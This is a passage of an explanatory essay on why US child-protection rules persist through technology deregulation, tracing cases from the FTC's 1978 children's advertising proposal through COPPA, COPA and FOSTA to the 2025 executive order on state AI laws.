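# Why child protection survives technology deregulation, and which AI harms that favours

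## What it means for child protection to survive deregulation

Deregulation means removing, postponing, blocking or declining to make rules for an industry. Governments that deregulate a technology often keep existing protections for children or add new ones. In the United States this pattern runs from television advertising in the 1970s to artificial intelligence in 2026. On 11 December 2025, for example, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to curb state laws on AI. A draft had leaked three weeks earlier, and Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described its two main methods, suing states over their AI laws and attaching conditions to federal grants. The draft also called for a federal law to override the state ones, with no exceptions. The signed text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*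 (2025), includes three exceptions. Under section 8(b), the president's advisers may not propose overriding "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on data centres, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

The order's exception for child safety laws limits only a proposal to Congress. The order does not protect those laws from the Justice Department task force that is to sue states, or from the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws, which can cost a state federal broadband money. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said at the signing that the administration would not push back on "kids safety". That assurance is wider than the exception, but it is not binding. The law firm Morrison Foerster, writing about the order for its clients, could not yet tell whether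 California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots (AI systems for ongoing social or emotional conversation) would be on the Commerce Department's list.

### Preemption, carve-outs and Section 230

In the United States, Congress and the states both make law, and under the Constitution federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, or by implication, when a state law contradicts a federal one or when federal rules on a subject leave no room for others. Some federal laws set a floor, which states may exceed, and others set a ceiling, which they may not. A ceiling with few federal rules beneath it is deregulation in practice, since it removes state rules and replaces them with little. A moratorium, which bans making or enforcing certain laws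 for a set period, has the same effect while it lasts.

A president cannot override state law just by signing an order, and for that reason Axios judged that the planned order would have "far less teeth than legislation". The order relies on the courts and federal agencies. Government lawyers can ask a court to strike down a state law because it burdens trade between states or conflicts with existing federal regulations. Agencies can write federal standards that displace state ones, and the order directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider one for AI reporting and disclosure. Federal departments can also withhold money, within limits set by the Supreme Court. The leading case on steering states with federal money concerned a measure to protect the young. In that 1987 case, as Morrison Foerster recounts, the Court let Congress push states towards more protection by holding back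 five per cent of highway funds from those that kept a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it refused to let Congress put a state's entire Medicaid funding at risk.

A carve-out exempts a subject from a broader rule. It leaves in place whatever protections the states have passed, or may pass later, but adds none of its own, and how much it preserves depends on its wording. The carve-out in the 2025 order covers only "otherwise lawful" child safety protections, so it does not help a law that fails in court on other grounds. The order also does not define "child safety protections", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a chatbot law that protects users of every age and adds a few duties towards minors.

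Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, also recurs throughout this history. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another". If someone posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally cannot sue the forum. A companion provision protects services that remove material in good faith. Section 230 also preempts state laws that impose inconsistent liability, and for three decades it has blocked many state laws and private lawsuits against internet companies. Federal criminal law still applies in full, and the statute specifically mentions the laws on the sexual exploitation of children. Chatbots fit the scheme badly because a company's own system composes the reply, and Congress had no reason in 1996 to consider whether such a reply counts as information from "another".

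### Four tests of survival

People who say that child protection "survived" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is rarely evidence for the rest.

In the weakest sense, child protection survives when a government that removes or blocks rules exempts those protecting children. The order of December 2025 does this in part. But an exemption for child safety laws does little in a state that has none, so enactment is a separate test. Ambrose, an analyst at a Washington technology think tank, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). That count is a poor guide to enactment, because legislatures pass only some of the bills their members introduce. A law that passes must then survive in court, where American companies and civil liberties groups challenge many such laws as limits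 on speech.

The hardest test is whether fewer children come to harm than would have without the measure. Rules that pass the other three tests can fail this one. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives an example from car regulation. Regulators required carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol. Some drivers used leaded petrol because it was cheaper, which ruined the converters and caused more pollution than a modest change to the engines would have allowed. An age check that teenagers can get round in a minute could fail in the same way. The later sections apply these four tests to each law and bill.

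### Why the exception might last

Scholars, judges and campaigners have offered five main explanations. More than one may be true, so it is useful to know what evidence would count against each.

Most politicians would say that nobody wants to be seen voting against children. *Social Construction of Target Populations* (Schneider and Ingram, 1993) offers an explanation. It sorts the groups that policy affects by power (votes, wealth, readiness to organise) and by public image. Veterans, who have power and a good image, are "advantaged"; big unions, which have power and a poor image, are "contenders"; drug addicts, who have neither power nor a good image, are "deviants"; and children, who are well liked but powerless, are "dependents". On this account, officials who want re-election gain by showing concern for dependents but have little reason to spend money on them, so they favour symbolic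 measures and exhortation and leave the work to lower levels of government or the private sector. They also rely on prohibitions because they do not regard dependents as self-reliant.

The 2025 order fits Schneider and Ingram's account, since exempting child safety laws cost the federal government nothing and left the subject to the states. The account also holds that officials find it hard to burden businesses that the public likes. When the public dislikes a powerful group, officials prefer complex, vague statutes that appear to burden the group heavily but impose little burden in practice. Whether the public now likes or dislikes large technology firms is an empirical question, and the answer should affect how strict children's laws become.

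Schneider and Ingram's theory would be weakened if expensive federal programmes for children outlasted a deregulating government while symbolic ones disappeared, or if legislators openly voted child protection down and suffered no political consequences. The political scientist Robert Lieberman also called their treatment of public images and policy "circular" in a published exchange with them, *Social Construction (Continued)* (1995). If the only proof that the public sees children as deserving is that laws favour them, the image cannot explain the laws. Schneider and Ingram had said in 1993 that researchers can measure images separately, through surveys, interviews and media coverage, and a fair test would have to do so. The public image of young people is also not always favourable. *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* (2020) notes that scholars have rarely applied the theory to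 young people and finds examples of them in all four of its categories. A law that treats a fifteen-year-old as a victim of an app relies on a different image from one that treats the same fifteen-year-old as a delinquent.

Yandle looks instead at who profits. He was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote his 1983 article, and he took its title from the American laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell illegally, also want them, because they shut down the legal competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle brought the story closer to a testable claim, that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He added that the bootleggers care about the details. They want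 a ban on Sunday sales but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, which would remove their customers.

A rule that serves someone's interest has a defender when reformers try to repeal it. Yandle thought full-scale deregulation unlikely wherever the two groups "vote together". If he is right, one would expect to find a firm supporting children's rules alongside the parents, such as a vendor of age checks or a large platform that can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up. One would also expect the surviving text to suit that firm. A children's law that lasted for years with no commercial beneficiary and the whole industry against it would be strong evidence against Yandle. However, a determined reader can find a bootlegger behind almost anything, and Yandle wrote in 1999 that they seem to be "everywhere" once one knows the theory. The claim can therefore be tested only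 if the investigator names the beneficiary and the favourable clause in advance.

Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that Yandle's 1983 article leaves out voters, a serious omission when the moral cause is as popular as child safety. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which applies his theory to a deregulatory administration, finds that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically from one administration to the next. If child safety wins under all of them, the theory does not explain why.

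Sceptics of regulation tend to prefer a third explanation, that these laws come out of moral panics. The term comes from the sociologist Cohen's (1972) *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of the British reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In a moral panic, a person, group or condition comes to seem a threat to society's values. The press presents it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and experts offer remedies. The alarm then fades, sometimes leaving new laws behind. Cohen wrote in a later introduction that calling something a panic means that people exaggerate it, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, and he did not mean that the problem was imaginary.

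One of his own examples involves children and technology. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool murdered a toddler, James Bulger, and the trial judge said violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers focused on one horror film, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later a senior police officer disclosed that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found neither that film nor anything like it.

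Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applied the idea to the internet. He defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. Thierer, then at a research centre that favours free markets, wanted education and adaptation instead of precautionary rules. He also argued that panics draw attention away from far more serious risks, which matters for any harm that competes with child safety for legislators' time. Ambrose makes a milder version of this argument about chatbots. She describes a "legislative reflex" to protect children from each new technology, but accepts that recent suicides and violence among young people show a clear need for effective rules.

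The panic explanation is easier to refute than it may seem, because the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set five criteria for a moral panic. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) lists them as concern, hostility towards a culprit, a degree of consensus, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm dies down as quickly as it flared. The label would therefore be wrong if good data showed that the harm was as large as the public fears, or if alarm stayed high for decades. Panic can still help explain why child protection lasts, because panics can leave institutions behind. Critcher recounts the American campaign of the early 1980s over missing children, which claimed that 1.5 million vanished each year. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984, the second of which set up a national centre, and from 1985 the press debunked the figures and attention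 declined. The centre still operates. Panic can thus explain why children's rules arrive in bursts and then stay. It is less good at explaining why an official writes a carve-out into a deregulating measure, when there may be no particular scare to respond to.

American lawyers would begin with what the courts allow. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island shop owner who had sold "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but New York made it a crime to sell them to anyone under seventeen, using a definition of obscenity adjusted to minors. The Court relied on parents' right to the law's support in bringing up their children and on the state's own interest in the welfare of the young.

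In Ginsberg, the Court required only that the New York legislature's belief in harm not be irrational. The legislature had declared such material a danger to the ethical development of youth. The justices thought it "very doubtful" that this was an accepted scientific fact, and noted that studies had neither demonstrated nor disproved a causal link. The Court could require so little proof because obscenity lies outside constitutional protection, and because the law left adults free to buy the magazines, including parents who wanted them for their children. The law survived in court, but the ruling leaves open whether it did any good.

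If child protection lasts because of law, we would expect American judges to uphold limits on minors that they reject for adults, and to be hostile to children's rules that restrict adults. We would also expect legislators, knowing this, to write rules for children that they would like to apply to everyone. The explanation would be weaker if courts repeatedly struck down children's laws that leave adults untouched, or if the exception for children were equally durable in countries without an American-style guarantee of free speech. The opinion also poses a difficulty, because the U.S. Supreme Court listed 35 other states whose obscenity laws already had provisions about minors. Political support for such provisions therefore seems to have come before the ruling, although the Court also cited many judges and commentators who had been urging legislatures to adopt them.

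The last and plainest explanation is that children really are more vulnerable than adults and cannot consent. The usual argument for leaving a technology alone is that adults can weigh its risks for themselves, and this does not apply to people who cannot. Justice Potter Stewart made a constitutional version of this point in his separate opinion in Ginsberg. He reasoned that freedom of expression presupposes a capacity to choose, and that a state may find that a child, much like a member of a captive audience, lacks that capacity in some precisely defined areas. He observed that states deny children the vote and the right to marry on the same ground. Someone who accepts this explanation can consistently support both deregulation and child protection, which none of the other four explanations quite allows.

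If vulnerability drives the law, protection should follow the evidence of harm. Legislators should act first where children suffer most, even when the harm is undramatic or hard to picture, and do less where young people cope as well as their parents. Adults whose capacity to choose is impaired, such as people with dementia or in a suicidal crisis, should get comparable protection. Laws that cover rare, vivid dangers but ignore common ones, or that stop at 18 when the harm continues into adulthood, would suggest that lawmakers are responding more to the image of the child than to children's actual condition.

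## 1978 to 2009: children's television and the early internet

The first case in the modern American record was a defeat for child protection. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed to restrict television advertising to children. In 1980 Congress took away much of the agency's power to do so, which shows that it is politically possible to oppose a measure for children.

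### The advertising rule of 1978

Three advocacy groups, among them Action for Children's Television, had petitioned the FTC to act. Westen (2006), the official who ran the proceeding, recalls three main proposals in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The FTC would ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. It would ban advertising to children aged about eight to eleven for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth. Makers of other sugary products, such as soft drinks, would have to add nutritional warnings or pay for separate messages against their own products.

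The legal case depended on how small children think. Psychologists told the agency that children of three to five believed the characters lived inside the television set, and that a cartoon tiger selling cereal seemed to them like a friend giving advice. Westen and his colleagues argued that any advertisement deceives a child who does not know that someone is selling to him, because he cannot discount what he hears. They also argued that the advertising was "unfair". Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, criticised the agency for relying mainly on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, when deception was a well-established standard with firmer limits.

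Ridicule did much of the early damage to the FTC's proposal. On 1 March 1978 the Washington Post, which usually supported an active FTC, said in an editorial that the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny". Pertschuk (1981), the FTC's chairman at the time, thought sober doubts about free speech would have hurt less. Mockery from a friendly newspaper showed any congressman who wanted to kill the proposal that he would run little political risk.

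The affected industries then raised $16 million to fight the rule, a sum Westen puts at a quarter of the FTC's budget. Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy companies joined broadcasters and wheat farmers. Cigarette companies, which did not advertise to children, contributed because they expected to be next. Legislators often combine measures to pool their supporters, but Westen came to regret having "bundled" so many remedies into one proceeding, because it organised every possible opponent at once.

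Congress let the FTC's funding lapse in the spring of 1980, and the agency briefly closed. Beales, in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, calls the closure of a single agency over a policy dispute almost unprecedented. Later that May, in the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, Congress barred the FTC from basing any rule on unfairness in the children's advertising proceeding or a substantially similar one. That bar had no end date, whereas for advertising in general Congress only cut off money for new unfairness rules during fiscal years 1980 to 1982. Congress therefore restricted the FTC more on children's advertising than on other advertising, the reverse of a carve-out for child protection. President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed the act, and Carter (1980), in *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, praised parts of it as modelled on his own programme against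 excessive regulation.

The FTC could still have acted against deception. But Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November and appointed a chairman who opposed the rule, and the FTC closed the proceeding in October 1981.

The proposed ban had practical problems as well as political ones. The staff concluded that children of six and under do not understand that advertising is meant to persuade, but could not write a workable rule to protect them. If the ban applied to programmes where young children made up half the audience, or even 30 per cent, it would cover only one network show, the much-praised *Captain Kangaroo*. At 20 per cent it would cover 24 network programmes, but up to four-fifths of their viewers would be older and not need the protection. Most of those programmes ran on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13 per cent of their viewing. It was also hard to define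 which sugary foods the ban should cover. Sticky foods harm teeth more than drinks do, so a rule based on tooth decay might have banned advertisements for raisins and allowed them for fizzy drinks.

In 2004 Beales, then director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, argued that the agency had succeeded when it attacked practices that parents could not see or control, such as television characters urging children to call premium-rate telephone numbers. It had failed, he said, when it tried to stop advertisements for food that parents themselves bought. He was arguing against a new ban on food advertising, and this reading of the history helped his case. Westen's reply to this kind of argument is that if parents really make the decisions, companies have no reason to spend $15 billion a year on advertising to children. He also thinks that deceiving a child is wrong whether or not a parent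 is present.

Even so, Beales's distinction helps explain how Congress could vote this way. The public image of children did not change between 1977 and 1980, but opponents presented a measure meant to protect children as one against parents, and many people opposed it on those terms. Later sponsors of children's laws rarely let their bills be seen that way, and most of the laws that lasted put parents in charge.

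### Children's television from 1984 to 1996

In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, set guidelines for the amount of advertising in children's programmes, using the industry association's voluntary code as its benchmark. It also required stations to keep advertisements separate from the shows. Under Reagan the FCC began to remove such rules. It first rejected a proposal to make commercial stations carry at least seven hours of children's programming because it found "no market failure", Currence (1984) reported in *Media Column*. In August 1984 it dropped every numerical guideline on television advertising, reasoning that viewers would desert stations that carried too much.

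The 1984 decision did not mention children. The broadcasters' association asked the FCC to clarify its position, and in 1986 the agency confirmed in two sentences and parts of two footnotes that the children's guidelines had also been eliminated. Action for Children's Television sued, and a federal appeals court ruled unanimously for the group in *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.* (Starr, 1987). The court reasoned that the FCC had held for more than a decade that children were more trusting than adults and needed protection from advertisers, so it could not trust the market to protect them without explaining why it had changed its mind.

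Judge Kenneth Starr sent the matter back for a better explanation, but did not hold that children must have advertising limits. Two years earlier, the same court had let the FCC refuse programming quotas because, according to the text on Justia, the agency had examined the video market as a whole and found no clear failure to serve children. The protection that survived in court had an official record of reasons behind it, which makes a rule harder to remove than to refuse. None of the five explanations in the previous section quite captures this, because it depends on ordinary administrative law and would apply equally to rules unrelated to children. In practice, though, children's rules tend to come with such records. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Told to Review Rules on Children's TV Shows* quotes Peggy Charren, who led the campaigning group, as saying "We won so big", which claimed more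 than the text of Starr's ruling supported.

Charren's side then went to Congress. A bill to limit advertising in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays passed the House of Representatives by 328 votes to 78 in June 1988, and the Senate approved it that autumn without a recorded vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress OKs Bill Curbing Ads in Children's TV Shows* describes a compromise that the broadcasters had decided to "live with". The bill's sponsors had dropped a ban on programmes built around the toys of companies that sponsored them. Reagan refused to sign the bill, declaring that "no policy concerns can override the requirements of the First Amendment", which guarantees freedom of speech (Reagan, 1988). Congress had already gone home, so it could not override him, although the House vote had been well above the necessary two-thirds.

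Two years later Congress passed almost the same advertising limits in the *Children's Television Act of 1990*. George H. W. Bush's White House wrote in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1990) that the administration "strongly opposes" the bill. But Bush neither signed nor vetoed it, and because Congress was still in session, it became law on 18 October. In his statement on the act (White House, 1990), Bush repeated Reagan's objections and invited a court challenge. Broadcasting had long had weaker constitutional protection than print, on the theory that frequencies are scarce, but Bush thought cable and video had made that theory outdated.

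Several things had changed since 1980. The new law limited the amount of advertising without banning any, so it resembled the industry's old code more than the FTC's plan. Congress had written the limits itself, so opponents could not accuse an agency of acting as a nanny. Advocates could also cite the six years without limits, saying that stations had added commercials after 1984. Most importantly, the main industry no longer fought the limits. Charren explained Bush's retreat by saying that "there was no constituency for a veto".

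The economist Thomas Hazlett gave a less flattering account of the industry's change of heart in Reason's *Selected Skirmishes* (1991). Television stations would break competition law if they agreed among themselves to sell fewer minutes of advertising, because scarcer minutes can fetch higher prices. A statute that imposes the same limit makes the arrangement legal. In Yandle's terms, Hazlett casts the stations as the bootleggers and identifies the advertising limit as the clause that benefits them. The evidence that profit was their motive is thin, however. The broadcasters' spokeswoman said only that the bill regulated content "in such a small way" that her members could accept it, and this grudging consent could reflect fear of something worse as easily as hope of profit.

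The act was also weaker than its support suggested. When a station applied to renew its licence, the FCC had to consider whether the station had served children's "educational and informational needs", but the act required no minimum number of hours. Congress authorised only $2 million for 1991 and $4 million for 1992 to fund educational programmes. It left the FCC to define a "program-length commercial", and the FCC proposed to count only shows that carried advertisements for a product tied to the show. According to Education Week (1990), this disappointed advocates who wanted the limits to cover cartoons created to sell toys. After the FCC adopted its rules, Charren told Education Week (1991) that it would have been hard to write anything weaker.

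In *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995), the FCC concluded that it could not tell whether the act had worked. Its staff had examined more than 320 licence renewals. A former network executive had counted the educational hours that the three big networks together offered children each week, and found 11¼ in 1980, 1¾ in 1990 and a planned 5¾ for the 1994–95 season. Broadcasters disputed his figures and reported that the average station had gone from about two hours in 1990 to 3.6 in 1993. But the stations had decided for themselves what was educational, and some had counted game shows and general news. In 1996, six years after Congress had declared that the market was failing children, the FCC told stations that three hours a week would satisfy the law.

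### The Communications Decency Act

By then Congress had turned to the internet. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was a deregulatory law, meant to open telephone and cable markets to competition. Congress included in it the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. Website operators had a defense if they checked ages with a credit card or an adult identification number.

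The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued at once, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*. The government relied on the 1968 *Ginsberg* ruling, but the Court found that the New York magazine law in that case differed greatly from the internet ban. The New York law covered only commercial sales, left parents free to buy the magazines and defined what it banned with some care. The internet ban also covered private individuals and charities, most of whom had no affordable way to check a reader's age and could obey only by removing material that adults had a right to see. As Beales notes, the justices have said repeatedly that the government cannot protect children by limiting adults to what is fit for children. In *Reno*, the Court also refused to apply the special reasons for regulating broadcasters to the internet.

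Section 230, another part of the act, survived. It began as an amendment by two congressmen who wanted online services to remove offensive material without taking on a publisher's liability. It originally had an exception for federal crimes, including child exploitation, and Congress added one for sex trafficking in 2018. The courts thus struck down the provision that restricted speech but kept the one that protected companies, though Congress had passed both to make the internet safer for families. Defenders of Section 230 would reply, with some justice, that it let services moderate at all.

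### The FTC asks for a law for children only

The FTC had meanwhile been studying online privacy since 1995 and wanted companies to regulate themselves. In March 1998, 40 of its staff spent two weeks visiting more than 1,400 commercial websites. They noted what personal information each site requested and what it told visitors about how that information would be used. They did not check for cookies or trace where data went, so the figures describe what sites disclosed. Table 1 gives the results for two of the survey's samples, drawn from *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) and the FTC.

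| What the sites did | General commercial sites (674) | Children's sites (212) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information | 92% | 89% |
| Gave any notice of their practices | 14% | 54% |
| Told children to ask a parent first | – | 23% |
| Said they would notify parents | – | 7% |
| Required a parent's consent beforehand | – | 1% (3 sites) |

*Table 1. The FTC's website survey, March 1998.*

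The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children and put off its decision about everyone else. On the only measure of openness in the table that allows a comparison, children's sites did far better than general ones. Some of the report's examples involving adults were also serious. A clinic's site asked about incontinence and prostate cancer, a car dealer's site collected Social Security numbers, and neither disclosed what would happen to the information. If evidence of bad practice had decided the matter, adults would have had at least as strong a claim to protection.

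Landesberg and colleagues also argued that children are easier to exploit and that a website can question them at home without a parent knowing. They cited an FBI investigation which found that predators were using online services to contact children. In one survey, 97 per cent of parents whose children used the internet said that sites should not sell or rent children's information. A commentator in Government Technology observed at the time that children's privacy was the area of privacy in which government had been willing to act.

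In 1998 the FTC gave industry time to regulate itself on adults' privacy but supported a law for children without waiting. Pitofsky (1998), in *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web*, told Congress in July, as the FTC's chairman, that a general privacy law would be necessary unless industry produced effective self-regulation by the end of the year. In September the FTC told Congress that a Senate bill on children's online privacy was "important and necessary", and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) passed in October. Pitofsky (1999) boasted that it had taken just four months. After the deadline for adults' privacy had passed, the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) reviewed the industry's progress, and the agency decided that a general law was not yet needed. It changed its mind in 2000, but Congress did not act.

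COPPA was part of an enormous 1998 spending law that also contained a second children's statute and the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The tax act put a three-year moratorium on new state and local taxes on internet access, with an exception to protect children. The act denied the moratorium's benefit to anyone who sold material harmful to minors online without restricting minors' access to it.

### How COPPA works

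COPPA regulates data collection and does not restrict what a child may see. It covers commercial websites and online services directed to children under 13, which the FTC judges from features such as subject matter, cartoon characters and advertising. It also covers those for a general audience, but only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13; it is not enough that the operator should have guessed.

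A covered operator must post a notice that explains what it collects and why. It must also notify the parent directly and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses the child's personal information. The statute requires a reasonable effort, given the available technology, to make sure that the person consenting is the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment or a call to trained staff. Parents may afterwards see the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The operator may not make a game or prize depend on more information than the activity needs, and it must keep the data secure. Exceptions cover small matters, such as answering a single question from a child by email.

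The FTC and state attorneys general enforce COPPA, and parents cannot sue under it. It preempts state laws that impose inconsistent liability. Companies can comply by joining an FTC-approved industry programme, known as a safe harbour, and following its rules.

The FTC had also asked for parents of children over 12 to receive notice and a chance to have the information removed. Congress left that out, and a 13-year-old has since had the same federal privacy protection online as an adult. The knowledge standard mattered as much, because a site that asks for a date of birth may learn that a user is 11 and take on legal duties, while a site that never asks usually has none. The easiest course for a large general service was to forbid under-13s in its terms and ask nothing further about age.

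### Pornography: one law that failed and one that lasted

The second children's statute in the 1998 spending law was the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which is still confused with COPPA. Congress passed it in response to *Reno*. It covered only commercial publishers on the web and borrowed the term "harmful to minors" from *Ginsberg*. A publisher that let anyone under 17 see such material faced up to six months in prison and fines of up to $50,000, unless it had checked ages by credit card or a similar method.

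COPA never took effect. A federal judge in Philadelphia blocked it in early 1999, and the case went to the Supreme Court twice. In 2004 the Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold, because filtering software on a family's computer seemed likely to restrict less speech and work better. A filter can block foreign sites, which an American criminal law could hardly reach. In 2007, after a full trial, the judge struck the law down. He found, among other things, that payment cards do not prove age, since minors use them. An appeals court upheld his ruling, and in January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

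The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 had the same aim but relied on funding conditions instead of the threat of prison. Schools and libraries that accept certain federal funds or discounts for internet access must install filters that block obscene images, child pornography and, for minors, images harmful to them. Libraries may switch the filter off for an adult with a lawful purpose. The Supreme Court upheld the act's library provisions in 2003 by six votes to three, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to do this. Libraries could also decline the money, as states could in the drinking-age case.

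The different outcomes support the legal explanation for the survival of child protection. Both laws were meant to protect children, had wide support in Congress, and concerned the same sort of image. But COPA required adults to prove their age to private websites before they could read lawful material, whereas under the filtering law they had to speak to a librarian. A law's survival in court is weak evidence of its effect, however. The filters cover schools and libraries, so they never applied to teenagers with a connection at home.

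### What COPPA did to children's internet use

COPPA was more durable than either, perhaps because it let companies say what they liked. It is less clear that it gave parents control. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), by danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai, Jason Schultz and John Palfrey, reports a national survey of 1,007 American parents with children aged 10 to 14. Facebook, like most large services, banned under-13s, but 55 per cent of the parents of 12-year-olds said that their child had an account. Of those, 82 per cent had known when the child signed up and 76 per cent had helped to create the account. Across the whole sample, 78 per cent thought it acceptable in some circumstances for a child to break a site's age limit.

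boyd and her colleagues concluded that the law had undermined the parents it was meant to help. Since Facebook would not take a parent's consent, a willing parent had to teach the child to lie, and the site then treated the child as older. The survey relied on parents' own accounts, and parents may admit to helping more readily than to being ignorant. It could not show how many children stayed off Facebook because of the rule. Still, a law designed around parental consent had produced very little of it on the service that mattered most.

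The record was poor even among products made for children. Irwin Reyes and colleagues, in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), examined 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps for Android phones. They ran each app on a modified phone while a program tapped the screen at random, and they logged what data the app read and where it sent them. Random taps cannot give a parent's verifiable consent, so any personal data the apps sent were sent without it. A majority of the apps were potentially in breach of COPPA, mostly because of code that developers had added from advertising and analytics companies. About 19 per cent sent personal information through components whose terms forbade their use in children's apps. The breaches were only potential because COPPA allows some identifiers for a service's internal operations, and the test could not always show the purpose. Nobody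 had checked compliance on this scale before, though, and the FTC had brought just 11 cases under the rule by 2004.

When regulators did enforce the rules, they could change how companies behaved. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York State, which alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels for advertising without parental consent. YouTube also agreed to make channel owners declare which videos were for children. From January 2020 it stopped personalised advertising on those videos and turned off features such as comments.

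Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin, James Cooper and Liang Zhong measured the effect in *COPPAcalypse?* (2024). They followed 5,066 leading American channels and compared how children's channels and the others changed over the same period. Children's channels produced 13 per cent less content and moved towards material for older audiences. Their views fell by 22 per cent, and viewing became more concentrated on the biggest channels. A related study by Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer found that developers of children's Android games released fewer feature updates after Google banned targeted advertising in them.

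Neither study estimates the benefit to children of no longer being tracked, and having fewer videos for small children may not be a loss. The pandemic also began weeks after YouTube's change and kept children at home, which could distort a comparison of children's and adults' channels, although one might expect it to raise views of children's videos. Still, the studies gave some support, decades later, to the objection Reagan and Bush raised in 1988 and 1990 that limits on advertising would shrink the supply of children's programmes.

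In January 2025 the FTC voted unanimously to amend the COPPA rule, days before Donald Trump returned to office and froze regulations that had not yet been published. The rule survived the freeze, and Trump's FTC published it in April, giving most operators until 22 April 2026 to comply. A company must now obtain separate consent before it passes a child's information to third parties, unless the service cannot work without doing so. The FTC said that training artificial intelligence does not qualify for this exception. The amendments also add biometric data, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, to the definition of personal information and forbid companies to keep children's data indefinitely. The age limit and the knowledge standard are unchanged because only Congress can change them.

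The FTC's cases of September 2025 rested on the older duties. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over videos it uploaded to YouTube without marking them as made for children, which allowed targeted advertising on them. The settlement requires Disney to review its YouTube videos and label them correctly unless YouTube adopts technology that can establish viewers' ages. A Chinese maker of toy robots settled a claim that its app had let another company collect children's locations. The FTC also sued the operator of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, alleging that it knew many of its users were under 13.

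## 2018 to 2025: sex-trafficking liability and age verification

COPPA limits what companies may do with children's data, but it does not make them liable for what their users post. In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230's protection against that liability for the first time, and supporters argued for the change in the name of trafficked children. From 2023 states revived compulsory age checks on pornography sites, which Congress had tried to impose in the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA) before courts blocked the law. Few legislators opposed either measure, but there is little evidence that either has protected children.

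### The first exceptions to Section 230

The campaign for the 2018 law centred on Backpage, a classified advertising site that was then the largest online market for commercial sex in the United States. Three young women sued it in Massachusetts, alleging that traffickers had advertised them there from the age of about fifteen. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed their claims under Section 230 because other people had written the advertisements, and said that any remedy would have to come from legislation. JD Supra's *Senate Approves Online Human Trafficking Bill To Amend Section 230* (2018) traces the bill to an 18-month Senate investigation led by Rob Portman, a Republican, and Claire McCaskill, a Democrat. The investigators found that Backpage had removed words suggesting that a person was underage before publishing advertisements.

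The House passed the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), known as FOSTA, by 388 votes to 25, and the Senate passed it by 97 to 2. Both margins were large enough to override a veto, as Ifrah Law's *Congress Passes the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking* (2018) noted. President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018. Four months earlier, the FCC under his chosen chairman had voted to repeal the net neutrality rules for internet providers, so the same government was removing rules from one part of the internet industry while adding them to another.

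Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions, so FOSTA's exceptions cover lawsuits by victims and prosecutions by states. A victim can now sue an online service under the federal trafficking statute if the conduct behind the claim violates the federal ban on sex trafficking. State prosecutors can bring charges under their own laws for conduct that would violate that ban. They can also prosecute conduct that would amount to a new federal crime, but only if promoting prostitution is illegal in the place the service targeted.

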